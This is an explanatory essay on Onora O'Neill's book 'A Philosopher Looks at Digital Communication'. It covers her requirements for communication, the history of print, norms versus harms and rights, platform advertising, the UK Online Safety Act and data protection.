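# Onora O'Neill's A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication (2022)

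## What communication requires, and what writing and printing did to it

*A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication* is a 150-page book by the philosopher Onora O'Neill about the ethics of communicating online. Cambridge University Press published it electronically on 20 January 2022 and in paperback on 10 February, although its copyright date is 2021. O'Neill, born in 1941, is known for her work on Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher who put duty at the centre of ethics. She is an emeritus professor at Cambridge and a crossbench (non-party) member of the House of Lords. She had been writing about trust and accountability for some twenty years before the book came out.

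The book has seven chapters in three parts. Part I (chapters 1 to 4) covers what communication involves, how earlier technologies disrupted it, and what people once hoped the internet would do for it. Part II examines how much of the ethics of communication can be covered by the two human rights that bear most directly on it, freedom of expression (chapter 5) and privacy (chapter 6). Part III is a single chapter on power and anonymity. In the preface, O'Neill describes her subject as "the ethics, not the regulation, of digital communication". She declines to assess particular legal proposals, since that would take an enormous book about many jurisdictions that would date quickly.

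Chapter 1, *Presuppositions of Communication*, narrows the subject further. O'Neill leaves out artificial intelligence, software design, the choice of algorithms, and every use of digital technology that isn't mainly for communicating with human beings. She thinks "digital ethics" is a misleading label, since people use tables for both eating and paperwork without supposing that there is a subject called "table ethics".

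The joke is a reasonable objection to lumping online banking together with online argument. It works less well for algorithms, because the choice of an algorithm often determines who sees a message, and who sees what is a large part of O'Neill's own complaint. In his review of *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication*, the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse mentions deepfakes as another topic the book might have covered, since these fabricated videos threaten video's role as a last resort for settling disputed facts.

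### Three requirements

O'Neill calls those who produce a communication originators and those it reaches recipients, so that she can discuss speakers, broadcasters and people posting on Facebook in the same terms. She argues that communication can succeed only if it is accessible, intelligible and assessable. It is accessible if the message can reach its recipients, whether across a room, along a chain of messengers or down a cable. It is intelligible if the two sides share at least part of a language or other system of symbols, such as music or traffic signs. It is assessable if recipients can interpret, check and challenge what they receive.

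That last requirement ranges from routine tasks, such as checking what somebody actually said, to more ambitious ones, such as working out what the speaker is trying to do, whether the evidence holds, and how much it all matters. O'Neill insists that recipients are agents too, who have to pay attention and interpret if communication is to succeed.

O'Neill classes all three requirements as technical. The classification matters because liars depend on these requirements as much as honest people do. A fraudster who emails a pensioner about a frozen bank account needs the email to arrive, the pensioner to be able to read it, and the pensioner to take it as something a bank might send and a customer should think about. A message can meet all three requirements and still be a lie, so O'Neill needs separate ethical and epistemic norms, such as honesty and accuracy, to say what is wrong with it.

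If no communication succeeds without assessability, it is odd that the fraud succeeds because the pensioner cannot assess it. In the preface, O'Neill writes that recipients must "see communication as open to assessment or interpretation of various types", and the pensioner does interpret the email and judge it by the logo at the top. But he cannot find out who sent it. Assessability must therefore come in degrees, and a message can get through with a low degree, while catching a lie requires a much higher one. O'Neill seems to accept this, since *Presuppositions of Communication* describes some online content as "unassessable, or less assessable".

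O'Neill argues that digital technology has enormously widened accessibility but often weakened assessability. Recipients often cannot tell who is addressing them, especially when somebody has hidden or falsified a message's provenance (where it comes from and who answers for it), and originators often cannot tell whom they are reaching, so they cannot judge what is safe to share. In *Rethinking the ethics of digital communication*, a review for the journal *Metascience*, Aytac (2023) treats this conflict between accessibility and assessability as the core of the book and calls it an elegant way to think about the trade-offs.

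The word "often" matters because wide reach does not by itself make a message hard to assess. A signed article on a newspaper's website reaches millions of people and remains about as easy to check as it was on paper. O'Neill uses the history of earlier technologies to try to explain what else has to go wrong.

### Socrates on the written word

The oldest way to send a message further is to ask other people to pass it on. O'Neill borrows a story from the philosopher Tony Coady about a wartime message that soldiers whisper from the front line back to headquarters. It starts as a request for reinforcements, because the troops are about to advance, and arrives as "Send three-and-fourpence, we are going to a dance".

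Writing solves that problem, since the words arrive as the author set them down. But it creates a new one, because a reader may have no idea who wrote them, whereas the officer at headquarters could see who was whispering the wrong words.

Plato has Socrates make this complaint in the *Phaedrus* (275d–e), written in the fourth century BC. O'Neill quotes the passage in *Communication and Democracy in a Digital Age* (2019), a lecture draft that predates the book. Socrates says that a written discourse roams everywhere, reaching both those who understand it and those who have no business with it, and does not know whom it should address. When critics attack it unfairly, it needs its father, the author, because on its own "it can neither defend itself nor come to its own support".

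In the draft, O'Neill says that writing separates speech content (the words) from the speech act (what somebody was doing in uttering them, such as promising, joking or accusing). A listener can use tone, gesture and setting to interpret the words, and can ask questions, but a reader may be able to do none of this. According to Aytac, chapter 3 of the book makes the same point, that written words are separated from their authors and from the circumstances in which they were produced, which makes them harder for recipients to understand and assess. Both parts of the present problem with digital communication therefore already existed with writing, since readers cannot question the author and the author cannot control who reads the text.

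The reviewer for the web magazine First of the Month retells another famous complaint from the *Phaedrus*. An Egyptian king tells the god who invented writing that it will make learners forgetful and give them the appearance of wisdom without the reality. O'Neill's argument does not need this complaint, which copyright law could not have remedied.

In a 2017 article, *The age of the cyber romantics is coming to an end*, O'Neill also argues that Socrates was wrong to blame the problems of writing on the separation of texts from authors. The problems arose because the ancient Greeks had not yet developed the practices of attribution, validation, authorisation and commentary on which writing now depends. Once those practices existed, people came to regard writing as an unusually reliable way to communicate, because it lasts and because readers can compare one text with another.

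This seems right, but knowing who wrote a book does not let anyone cross-examine the author, who may have been dead for centuries. Later readers had other books, commentaries and rival editions as a substitute for the conversation Socrates wanted. If that is how the repair worked, it is mildly encouraging for the internet, because people can make online claims checkable without recreating face-to-face talk.

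Plato may not have shared the worry. Sutherland (2023) argues in *Plato's Prescription* that Plato uses his own written dialogue to guide the reader's soul towards knowledge, even while he points beyond the limits of the written word, and that he does not forbid writing. In her draft, O'Neill concludes directly from the passage that Socrates stuck to speech because he distrusted writing. Readers who agree with Sutherland will want O'Neill to consider more carefully whose view the dialogue expresses. Her historical argument holds either way, because it requires only that someone in antiquity saw the difficulty and that later readers found ways around it.

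### Printing, imprints and publishers

Printing brought the difficulty back on a larger scale. A press could produce many copies, some without the author's permission, and buyers might not be able to tell which were authorized. Aytac reports O'Neill's example of a fake text that circulates under a respected author's name. Readers who don't know who produced it can't hold that person to account.

The remedies came slowly. Laws and customs defined the responsibilities of authors, printers and publishers. Copyright gave authors a claim against unauthorised copies. Imprints, which name those responsible for published material, gave readers somewhere to direct a complaint. Conventions of attribution made plagiarism easier to spot. More people also came to work between originator and recipient. O'Neill calls them intermediaries, and in her 2019 draft she includes translators, librarians and archivists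 as well as editors and publishers. In the twentieth century legislators and regulators extended similar arrangements to broadcasting and film.

Under this system, an editor might refuse the forged pamphlet. If it appears anyway, a missing or unfamiliar imprint is a warning. Readers can check a library catalogue to see what the supposed author really published, and the author can sue, or print a denial under a publisher's name that readers already know. Through these steps readers learn whom to ask and whom to blame, which is very useful even though none of the steps establishes that what the pamphlet says is false.

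In a November 2020 interview on the podcast Stories of Impact, *The Ethics of Communication with Dr. Onora O'Neill*, O'Neill said that intermediaries provided quality control, and that the law regulated them but set only very broad limits on what they published. Risse adds that people called journalists "the Fourth Estate" from the late eighteenth century, and that an individual journalist could normally gain influence only by being identifiable.

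None of this was quick or complete. The British Parliament wrote copyright into law in 1710 with the Statute of Anne. When Charles Dickens toured the United States in 1842, as O'Neill notes in the draft, American printers were pirating his books, and the British statute could not stop them. re-imagine.eu, in *Why europe*, quotes her as saying, on an occasion it does not identify, that it took about two and a half centuries to reconcile, "to some extent", what printing had done. Gutenberg printed his Bible in the 1450s, so the count fits the statute of 1710, but Dickens was still losing money to piracy 132 years later. The old system also had failings once it was in place, and Aytac notes that O'Neill does not romanticise it.

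### How far the precedent reaches

Writing and printing both separated messages from their speakers, and in both cases people found ways to make the messages checkable again. A medium that separates the two therefore need not stay untrustworthy forever. But this history doesn't show that the internet will follow the same path, because the cases are few and involve technologies that societies have had centuries, or at least decades, to absorb.

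In the preface, O'Neill claims only that past remedies "may offer clues", and elsewhere she gives reasons to doubt that they will transfer easily. In the 2019 draft, she points out that digital technology spread just as economies were globalising and states were losing some of their capacity to regulate. A printing press was hard to move and easy to locate, whereas the leading technology companies, O'Neill observes, own little physical infrastructure for their wealth and can easily shift jurisdictions. In *Onora O'Neill, Okiem filozofa. Komunikacja cyfrowa*, a Polish review of the translated book, Śliwak (2025) reports O'Neill's view that print and television caused similar problems but that digital communication differs in its reach and speed. Risse, another reviewer, thinks standards of accountability are much harder to develop now, partly because so many people can publish.

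Two further differences get less attention. Everyone who picks up a printed pamphlet reads the same text, so an opponent can reply to it. A message that its sender targets at selected people may never reach anyone inclined to answer it, and an imprint alone would not change that. The remedies for printing also almost entirely helped readers, who could find out about authors and publishers, and did nothing to help authors learn who their readers were. The history of print therefore offers little help with the other side of O'Neill's diagnosis, which concerns originators who cannot see their audience.

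The reviewer in First of the Month thinks O'Neill is still too hopeful, based on a single sentence. She writes that if those who control or fund digital communication cannot be identified, it will be "hard—perhaps impossible—to hold them to account". The reviewer thinks "perhaps impossible" shows "more optimism than the situation inspires", as though regulation and reform might yet make the internet resemble a university or a court of law.

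The word "perhaps" is weak evidence for that. In the sentence, O'Neill warns about what follows if nobody can identify the people in charge, without predicting whether anybody will. Her remarks outside the book are mixed. In HuffPost's *Onora O'Neill*, an interview from when she won the Berggruen Prize in 2017, she wondered whether democracy would last another twenty years if the problem went unsolved. Asked on the 2020 podcast whether she was an optimist, she said "I think I probably am", and added that it would take a long time and some regulation.

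The reviewer's better argument is that universities, courts and research institutes grew up around the written word, partly to contain the dangers that Plato had described, whereas the people who built the large platforms were proud of breaking things. O'Neill's draft lends this some support. She expects technology companies to act against harms to individuals, such as fraud and bullying, because those harms drive customers away. She is "much less sure" that they will act against harms to culture and democracy, because the anonymous uses of their technology that cause such harms are central to how they make money. Authors who lost income to pirates had a strong reason to want copyright, but a company that sells anonymous influence has no comparable reason to want imprints.

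## Why O'Neill puts norms before harms and rights

In 1721 the French writer Montesquieu published *Persian Letters*, a novel in which Persian travellers write home about the strange customs of France. Censorship made it risky to mock the French monarchy openly, but his readers understood that he was mocking it. Booksellers in pre-revolutionary France also got erotic literature past the censors by selling it as *livres philosophiques* ("philosophical books"), a label their customers understood.

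Both cases appear near the start of chapter 2, and in her 2019 draft O'Neill uses them to argue that rules about speech content often backfire. If censors ban a word or a topic, people find a euphemism, as she says they do in China today, or move the story abroad. People can also quote a forbidden word, or use it ironically, without doing anything the censors wanted to stop. A list of banned content will therefore miss some of the acts it is meant to prevent and catch others that are innocent.

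In July 2019 O'Neill told the House of Lords Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies that Montesquieu had set his criticism in "a fictitious ancient Persia". But many of his *Persian Letters* describe Paris in his own lifetime. If anything, this supports her point, because he barely disguised the content and mainly changed who seemed to be speaking.

The summary of chapter 2, *Acts and Content, Norms and Harms* (2022), contains a more basic argument, that an ethics of communication can't look at content alone because content reaches nobody unless an originator acts to convey it. The premise is true, but poison also reaches nobody unless somebody delivers it, and governments still regulate poisons. The law bans images of child sexual abuse largely regardless of the sender's intent, and few people think it shouldn't. O'Neill's argument is much stronger for words, because their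 meaning depends on how people use them. She told the committee that fact-checkers struggle for this reason. Before checking a statement, they have to decide whether it is a statement of fact at all, and people who have caused offence tend to reply that they were joking.

In his 2025 review, Śliwak connects chapter 2 with J. L. Austin and John Searle, who developed the theory of speech acts, and chapter 1 with Searle and Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that understanding depends on culture and dialogue. These links are Śliwak's own, and the book's index lists none of the three philosophers. He explains that somebody who says "I promise you" is making a promise, not describing one, so the utterance can succeed or misfire but can't be true or false. He then suggests that such utterances create information bubbles online, which seems a stretch, since a fake news story is an ordinary false assertion.

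O'Neill's view fits better with another of Austin's distinctions, between what people do in saying something, such as warning or accusing, and the effects of their saying it, such as frightening the listener. She wants ethics to begin with what people do in speaking, while people who begin with harm focus on the effects.

### Honesty, accuracy and the other norms

According to its index, O'Neill's book discusses several kinds of norm on pages 24 to 27. Ethical norms include honesty, civility and discretion. Epistemic norms include accuracy, consistency, coherence and respect for evidence. Technical norms presumably include legibility, audibility and correct grammar, along with the accessibility, intelligibility and assessability discussed in chapter 1. Harmony is presumably an aesthetic norm. "System" norms seem to concern institutional matters such as transparency. In a Lords debate nine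 months after the book appeared (Hansard, *Freedom of Expression (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2022), O'Neill offered "a smattering" of the norms she cares about most: honesty, accuracy, civility, reliability and respect for evidence.

Her argument relies mainly on the norms of honesty and accuracy, and a speaker can meet one while violating the other. She gave the 2019 committee the example of somebody who says that the moon is made of blue cheese. If he believes it, he is honest but inaccurate, and he is spreading misinformation. If he knows it is false, he is spreading disinformation. A badly informed liar might also tell the truth by accident, and he would still have been dishonest even though his claim would pass any fact-check.

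Norms can also conflict, as honesty and discretion do when a neighbour asks about a friend's illness. O'Neill leaves such cases to practical judgement, by which she means working out how to respect several requirements at once in a particular situation. This makes her view less rigid than a list of norms might suggest, but also less helpful to readers who want a definite answer.

### Lies that hurt nobody

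In *The Ethics of Online Communication*, an article linked to the book, O'Neill argues that legislators worried about online speech should look at whether actions are wrong rather than start with harm, as they usually do, because the same action may do harm in one context and none in another. *New Book by Onora O'Neill on the Ethics of Online Communication*, a notice from PERITIA, a project whose board she chairs, adds that the article discusses how hard it is to define online harm.

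Aytac gives the fullest report of the argument in chapter 2. O'Neill argues that it is very hard to predict what a type of action will lead to. Lying is generally harmful, but many lies hurt nobody, and people who spread misinformation sometimes fail to do the damage they intended. Because kinds of speech act are so unreliably linked to harms, she concludes that norms should have the central role.

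Suppose a man tries to trick his followers out of voting by telling them that the polling stations close at six, when they close at ten, but all his followers have already voted. He has harmed nobody, so he did nothing wrong under a test that counts only actual harm, even though he did exactly what he would have done if the trick had worked.

Proving harm is also difficult. O'Neill told the 2019 committee that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had targeted black women, most of whom had previously voted for Barack Obama, with messages suggesting that it wasn't really worth voting this time. Each message is just an opinion, so a fact-checker couldn't rule it true or false. Thousands of them might change who votes, but nobody could say which message made the difference, or whether any did.

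These examples show that we can't judge each message only by whether it did damage, but lying could still be wrong because lies tend to do damage. Countries ban drunk driving because of the risk, even though most drunk drivers get home without hitting anyone. A rule against lying could be based on expected harm in the same way, and the man who gave the false closing time would have broken it.

O'Neill's best answer is that anyone who accepts a norm of honesty can object to a lie without waiting for evidence of its effects. Legislators can judge roughly how dangerous drunk driving is from accident figures, but they have no comparable figures for misleading political messages. She told the committee that "We don't know whether this is influential" is a weak response to anonymous interference in elections.

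But then the norm needs a justification that doesn't depend on harm, and the book's index lists only one page on the justification of norms, the last of chapter 2. Śliwak thinks that judgements about online conduct need an ethical theory behind them, and ultimately an account of human nature, though he admits that he may be reading more into O'Neill than is there. O'Neill's earlier work on Kant does supply an argument against deception that doesn't depend on harm. Deception cannot be a principle for everybody, because if everybody acted on it, nobody would believe anyone and there would be nobody left to deceive.

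Risse offers a softer justification in his review. He writes that people should respect these standards partly because doing so makes them the kind of persons they have good reason to be, and partly because it "makes the social world a certain way". The second reason is about consequences, which O'Neill also appeals to when she warns that anonymous interventions destabilise democracy. So her argument leaves a place for harm in ethics. She shows, fairly convincingly, that harm is a poor way of deciding individual cases, even if it is a large part of why anyone cares about honesty.

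### Private harms, public harms and the Online Safety Act

O'Neill also thinks that legislators who start with harm consider only some harms. She calls harms to individuals private, and harms to shared goods such as culture and democracy public. When the British government presented its Online Harms White Paper in April 2019, she welcomed it in the Lords but complained that it dealt with private harms and had little about harms to democracy. According to Hansard, the minister, Lord Ashton, replied that one White Paper could not cover everything and that the Cabinet Office would soon report on the rest. The White Paper's definition of online harms did mention damage to national security and trust, so her complaint applies more to its proposals than to its definition.

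The White Paper led to the Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023. The Act's opening clause, which appears as an amendment in UK Parliament's *Online Safety Bill*, gives its general purpose as making online services "safer for individuals in the United Kingdom". In Hansard's *Second Reading* (2023), another minister, Lord Parkinson, explains that all the services the Bill covers must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and act proactively against priority offences such as terrorism and child sexual abuse. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some legal material, including pornography and content that promotes suicide or eating disorders. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

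The requirements for adults are lighter. The largest platforms must enforce their own terms of service and offer tools for avoiding certain kinds of content or filtering out unverified users. The duty to enforce terms of service is closer to O'Neill's norms than to a harm test, because a platform that promises to remove abuse and then tolerates it has broken its word whether or not anyone is harmed. Beyond these duties, Parkinson said it would be wrong for the government to "interfere with what legal speech is permitted on private platforms". Ministers had by then dropped clauses about content that was legal but harmful to adults. In Hansard's *Online Safety Bill*, Baroness Fox calls those clauses "censorious" and says she is delighted to see them go. Their removal gives some support to O'Neill's view that harm is a poor test, but a law against incivility would have met the same opposition.

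One offence in the Act, under section 179, is close to her approach. It is a crime to send a message one knows to be false, without reasonable excuse, intending to cause physical harm or more than trivial psychological harm to its likely audience. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone came to harm. But somebody who lies to win votes or attract clicks doesn't have the required intention, and the man with the false closing time would probably not be guilty either. The Act does cover some public harms, since its priority offences include foreign interference, a crime under national security law.

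Enforcement of the Act in 2026 has mostly concerned illegal material and the protection of children. In September Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for failing to answer a request for information. In October it received the first quarterly report from X on how the platform handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag. In November it published stricter rules under the heading *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

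Even here, Ofcom's powers are limited. Oliver Griffiths (2026), its group director for online safety, told a Lords committee in the letter *Online Safety Act* that Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a site or cut off its income merely because the owner hasn't paid a fine. He also said that Ofcom finds fines particularly hard to collect from overseas sites with no assets in Britain.

The government relies largely on education to deal with ordinary inaccuracy. In Westminster Brief's *Online Hate Speech*, a record of a Lords exchange in June 2026, a minister answers a question about misinformation by pointing to a plan for improving media literacy. O'Neill had already written, in her 2017 article on the "cyber romantics", that digital literacy was a good idea but could hardly be expected to remedy serious wrongs.

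O'Neill does not appear to have spoken on the Bill itself. Her latest speech on communication in Hansard is the one from October 2022, three months before the Lords began to debate the Bill.

### From duties to rights

One appeal of starting from human rights rather than harm is that nobody has to measure the damage before objecting to a violation. In her preface, O'Neill calls freedom of expression and privacy "important ethical requirements". But she objects that many people now let these two rights override every other norm of communication, unless a law or an institution insists on that norm.

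She traces this to a change in Western ethics. According to the 2019 draft, it traditionally focused on what people ought to do, but in the twentieth century it shifted to what they ought to receive, or what rights they have. The First World War had discredited duty by associating it with extreme patriotism, and the book refers to Wilfred Owen's poem "Dulce et Decorum Est", which attacks the "old lie" that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. When governments tried to restore shared standards in the 1940s, they wrote them down as rights. Risse's summary puts more weight on modern states that enlisted dutiful citizens to subdue other parts of the world.

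Rights were not new in 1948. The French Declaration of 1789 included a right to speak, write and print freely, but it called this the "free communication of ideas and opinions" and made citizens answerable for abusing it. This supports O'Neill's view that something changed when "expression" became the standard term.

O'Neill also makes a logical argument that doesn't depend on the history. One person's right matches a duty owed by others, so if Anna has a right to express herself, other people have a duty not to stop her. Anyone who starts from rights can work out these matching duties but will overlook duties that match no right, such as the duty to help people in need. This is an imperfect duty, meaning that each of us can choose whom to help and when, so no particular person has a right to our help.

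O'Neill treats honesty as a perfect duty, one that leaves no choice about whether to comply. In a footnote she quotes a German song that begins "Always practise loyalty and honesty", and points out that the word is "always", not "sometimes". Yet she holds that honesty has no counterpart right and that public authorities cannot enforce it.

O'Neill's claim is too strong. A pensioner who loses his savings to a fraudulent email has a right that the fraudster violated, and the courts will enforce it. The claim is more convincing for a good deal of other online falsehood, such as an invented drug trial result posted for anyone to read. Such a post is plainly dishonest, but it is hard to say whose right it violates, particularly if nobody acts on it.

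### Expression without an audience

O'Neill thinks the human rights documents of the 1940s encouraged people to forget the difference between expression and communication. Someone who shouts on an empty moor has expressed himself but has communicated with nobody. "Freedom of expression" gradually replaced more specific rights, such as press freedom and academic freedom. It protects originators but, she writes in the draft, is "silent" about the needs of audiences.

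"Silent" is an exaggeration, because Article 19 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights mentions recipients when it protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information. But O'Neill has a reply. She finds that audience rights such as freedom of information require only that somebody make the material available. Nobody has to make sure that recipients can understand or assess it, so a government can comply by publishing 4,000 pages of unreadable data.

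The reviewer for First of the Month quotes her description of "libertarian versions of populism", in which free expression is central and people ignore other standards or take them for granted. The reviewer's own example is the many YouTube comments whose writers express something without much concern for communicating it. O'Neill is less worried about these than about companies. She told the Lords in 2022 that technology firms and data brokers relish the idea that they too have freedom of expression, since it lets them do things they perhaps shouldn't. She told the 2019 committee that she finds it very plausible, as John Stuart Mill argued, that regulation of individuals expressing themselves should wait until their speech causes harm.

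She also notes that if a rights violation is the only recognised objection to speech, people who dislike something that was said have to claim, "with a bit of a stretch", that it violates rights. This seems true of many online arguments, where it would be simpler to object that a remark was false or cruel.

O'Neill uses the philosopher Bernard Williams to challenge the idea that unrestricted expression leads to truth. In a passage that the First of the Month reviewer quotes, Williams observes that in universities, research institutes and courts of law "speech is not at all unregulated". Outsiders cannot walk in and interrupt with insults or irrelevant remarks, and nobody thinks that letting them do so would help people find the truth.

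Williams is right about courts, but a court has a judge, a defined question and limits on who may take part. Public debate has none of these, and one of its purposes is to let outsiders criticise judges and professors. The passage shows that people who want the truth accept norms for speech, but it doesn't settle who should uphold those norms in public. O'Neill would not want to leave that to the state alone, since she treats honesty as a duty that public authorities can't enforce.

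### Would adding duties to rights be enough?

Risse agrees with O'Neill that people need to talk more about duties "or, in any event, responsibility". But he thinks doing so would answer much of her criticism of human rights. Excessive talk of duty produced a reaction in favour of rights, and he suggests the twenty-first century is a good time to bring duties and rights back together.

Human rights documents give O'Neill some support. Article 29 of the Universal Declaration states that everyone has duties to the community, and Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights attaches "duties and responsibilities" to freedom of expression. In Article 10, however, the phrase introduces the grounds on which a state may restrict expression by law, whereas O'Neill thinks people should be honest even where the law should not interfere.

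Risse and O'Neill would agree about most cases. Both would condemn the invented drug trial, Risse because the poster exercised a right irresponsibly and O'Neill because the poster was dishonest. Both also think rights matter, and Risse acknowledges that O'Neill doesn't want to go back to the old language of duty. They differ mainly over whether rights-talk is merely incomplete or tends to hide what it leaves out. Even this difference is small, because Risse concedes most of what O'Neill needs when he writes that honesty, civility and tact are not best understood as demands that individuals can make.

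## Free platforms, advertising and democratic discussion

Opening a Facebook account is free, and most users never pay the company anything. Suppose a woman joins to keep up with her running club. She gives Facebook her age and town, and it then records which posts she stops to read, whom she messages and what she clicks. Many other websites and apps also send it data about her visits, because their owners have installed its tracking code. From this data, Facebook's software guesses that she runs, that she may be about to move house, and perhaps how she votes.

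Advertisers then pay to reach users. A shoe shop, for example, sets a budget and asks the platform to show its advertisement to women in Yorkshire who run. When one of these women next opens the app, an automated auction picks one of the competing advertisers, and the platform charges the winner for the view or the click. The shop gets a report on how many people saw the advertisement and how many responded, but it doesn't get the woman's name unless she clicks through and buys the shoes. A political campaign can use the same process to reach people it hopes will vote or people it hopes will stay at home.

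In the Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies' *Corrected oral evidence* (2019), O'Neill calls the people who supply the data "users—note: not customers". An ordinary shop serves the person who pays, so it loses her money if it treats her badly. On a free platform, the woman in Leeds is the user and the shoe shop advertising to her is the customer, and the company makes money by giving customers some influence over users. The index of O'Neill's book has entries for this contrast and for the customers' lack of accountability.

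Iosifidis and Andrews, in *Regulating the Internet Intermediaries in a Post-Truth World*, call platforms two-sided markets, meaning businesses that have to attract both people who provide data and advertisers who buy their tracked attention. A user can temporarily become a customer, as the club secretary does if she spends £20 promoting a race. Users also have some power, because a platform that loses them has nothing to sell.

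Commercial television has worked in much the same way for decades, and viewers didn't pay for it either. But everyone watching a channel saw the same advertisement, just as everyone reading a printed pamphlet saw the same text. The woman in Leeds can't tell what her neighbour sees, or why the platform chose her.

### Selling data and selling an audience

Risse writes that platforms make money "by selling data to third-parties", and concludes that the public sphere is "outsourced to the highest bidder". Yet he also quotes Mark Zuckerberg's reply when Congress asked in 2018 about Facebook's business model: "Senator, we run ads." Selling data and selling advertising are different businesses. A company that sells data hands over a file, which the buyer can copy, combine with other files and sell again. A company that sells advertising has a strong reason to keep the file, because advertisers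 will pay repeatedly to reach people selected with it.

O'Neill also sometimes blurs the distinction between selling data and using it to target advertising. She told the Select Committee that the companies sell users' data "for the purpose of providing advertising". She was more precise in a July 2018 speech, when, according to Hansard, she said that social media companies make money from data by using it to organise and target advertisements. Her complaint about sales does apply to data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information. On the Stories of Impact podcast, she describes people sending an ordinary email or tweet and later receiving messages from strangers because brokers have sold the information they gave away.

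The Cambridge Analytica scandal, which O'Neill mentions, involved data that left the platform. Flew (2018) reports in *Platforms on Trial* that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used an online quiz to obtain the personal data of up to 87 million Facebook users, and that the data went to clients including Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Only about 270,000 people had taken the quiz. The rest were their Facebook friends, whose details Facebook then allowed apps to collect without the friends' consent.

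Śliwak says O'Neill uses the Cambridge Analytica scandal to show how personal data can help to manipulate public opinion. The scandal clearly shows that Facebook lost control of the data. It is weaker evidence of manipulation, because Britain's Information Commissioner reported in October 2020 that the firm had mostly used commonly available techniques and that some of its staff doubted their accuracy.

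The distinction affects what a remedy could achieve. A ban on passing data to third parties would have stopped Cambridge Analytica, but it would not change the advertisements the woman in Leeds sees, because nobody has to pass on her data to show them to her.

### What people hoped for

Few people expected the internet to become mainly an advertising business. The summary of chapter 4, *Digital Hopes* (2022), describes enthusiasts who thought that unparalleled connectivity would improve communication, science and politics. They expected better-informed citizens to take a fuller part in public deliberation, and governments to find it harder to withhold information.

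Some of this happened. O'Neill said on Stories of Impact that individuals can now take part in discussions with think tanks, academics and journalists, or listen in on them, and that most people had seen more of this during the pandemic. She also admits to some earlier naivety. She was living in Berlin when the Wall fell in 1989, and she thinks that she and many others were too complacent afterwards about the spread of democracy.

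In the King's Review's *Power and publication* (October 2013), O'Neill said that people had spent twenty years treating the internet as "a lovely playground" when it was turning into "an arena of power". More than four years before the Cambridge Analytica story broke, she suggested asking what the technology could do to the weakest people and what advantages it gave the strongest institutions.

O'Neill traces what went wrong to the internet letting everyone bypass intermediaries such as editors. An editor could reject an article because it embarrassed the newspaper's owner or because it was false. Enthusiasts looked forward to the end of the first kind of rejection and thought too little about losing the second. As Aytac reports the argument, the gatekeepers of the older media lost their power to enforce norms such as accuracy, and noise and hostility overwhelmed ordinary users. O'Neill was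 blunter in the Lords in January 2019, where Hansard records her calling the wholesale destruction of intermediaries "a form of cultural vandalism".

"Destruction" is too strong a word, since newspapers and broadcasters still exist and O'Neill recommends several of them. But they have lost money as well as influence. The shoe shop might once have bought advertising space in the *Yorkshire Evening Post*, helping to pay a reporter to sit through council meetings. In the notes to her article *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), O'Neill cites both the Cairncross Review, a report for the British government on sustaining journalism, and figures on the falling earnings of professional writers.

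O'Neill concedes that the old intermediaries sometimes failed, and she wants editors to be accountable too. She gave evidence to the Leveson Inquiry, which examined the British press after journalists had hacked people's phones. During the debates on the Data Protection Bill in November 2017, she argued that newspapers should regulate themselves to an externally audited standard. Lord Black, a newspaper executive, called the amendments she supported "profoundly dangerous".

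The platforms took over part of the editors' job, deciding which posts to recommend, bury or remove, but they don't accept an editor's responsibility for what appears. O'Neill told the Select Committee that she used to favour treating them in law as publishers. She dropped the idea because a publisher has to read what it publishes, which nobody can do when "every Tom, Jane and Harry posts content". She concluded that the platforms "are designed not to be responsible".

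The Online Safety Act has since given platforms in Britain some responsibilities, but it doesn't require them to check whether ordinary political posts are accurate. It isn't obvious that the Act should require this, since doing so would make a few companies the judges of political truth. O'Neill recognises this danger, and told the committee that who moderates matters a great deal.

### Two doubts about privacy law

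Stricter privacy law might help with problems that begin with data about users, but an advertisement can be dishonest without violating anyone's privacy. O'Neill values privacy, which she says lets citizens try out unpopular thoughts without strangers immediately hearing of them. But according to the summary of chapter 6, *Duties and Rights 2* (2022), the wording of the right to privacy in the main human rights documents is "quite dated", and one right is unlikely to do much for the ethics of communication.

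O'Neill's first doubt about data protection law is that it depends on a boundary between personal and other data that nobody can draw. The law protects personal data, meaning data about a living person who can be identified from them. In an October 2017 speech, included in *All 4 Baroness O'Neill of Bengarve contributions to the Data Protection Act 2018*, she said that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to think that preventing leaks would prevent identification. Now people identify each other by inference, as a reader of detective stories works out who did it from the clues. For example, someone could identify a woman from a file of anonymous running routes if most of her runs start at her front door.

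Much of the material for such inferences is public, so the organisations that data protection law regulates don't control it. O'Neill told the Select Committee that studies, which she didn't name, could identify 12 or 15 per cent of the people in supposedly protected data, such as hospital patients. She expected artificial intelligence to make this easier.

The law partly addresses this, because its definition of personal data includes data about people who can be identified indirectly. The running routes therefore count as personal data if somebody can trace them to her. But then almost any data may count, depending on what else its holder knows, and a company can't always tell in advance which of its files the law covers.

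A law with a vague boundary can still be useful. In March 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a case brought by a British campaigner, Tanya O'Carroll, by agreeing to stop using her personal data to target advertisements at her. She had relied on the legal right to object to direct marketing. A profile of her interests was clearly personal data, even without a perfect definition of the term.

O'Neill's second doubt concerns consent. *Informational privacy and data protection* (Manson and O'Neill, 2012) treats informed consent as a way of waiving a norm. A patient, for example, can waive the prohibition on cutting people open for a particular operation. Informed consent took its modern form in medical research. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the trial of Nazi doctors, made voluntary consent essential to experiments on human beings, and the World Medical Association set out further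 requirements in its Declaration of Helsinki in 1964.

Internet users are asked for consent all day, whereas a patient who agrees to an operation usually makes one serious decision, with somebody there to answer questions. In her 2017 speech, O'Neill describes someone who ticks a box and so consents to 45 pages of prose that they haven't read and probably wouldn't have understood. She calls this a "fiction of consent".

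O'Neill also criticises the standard of consent in medicine, though. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers must make sure that participants have understood a long list of things, including how the study is financed, and she calls that a fiction "of a completely different sort". If patients can't meet the full standard even with a doctor at the bedside, it is hopeless to expect it of someone trying to read a message from her running club.

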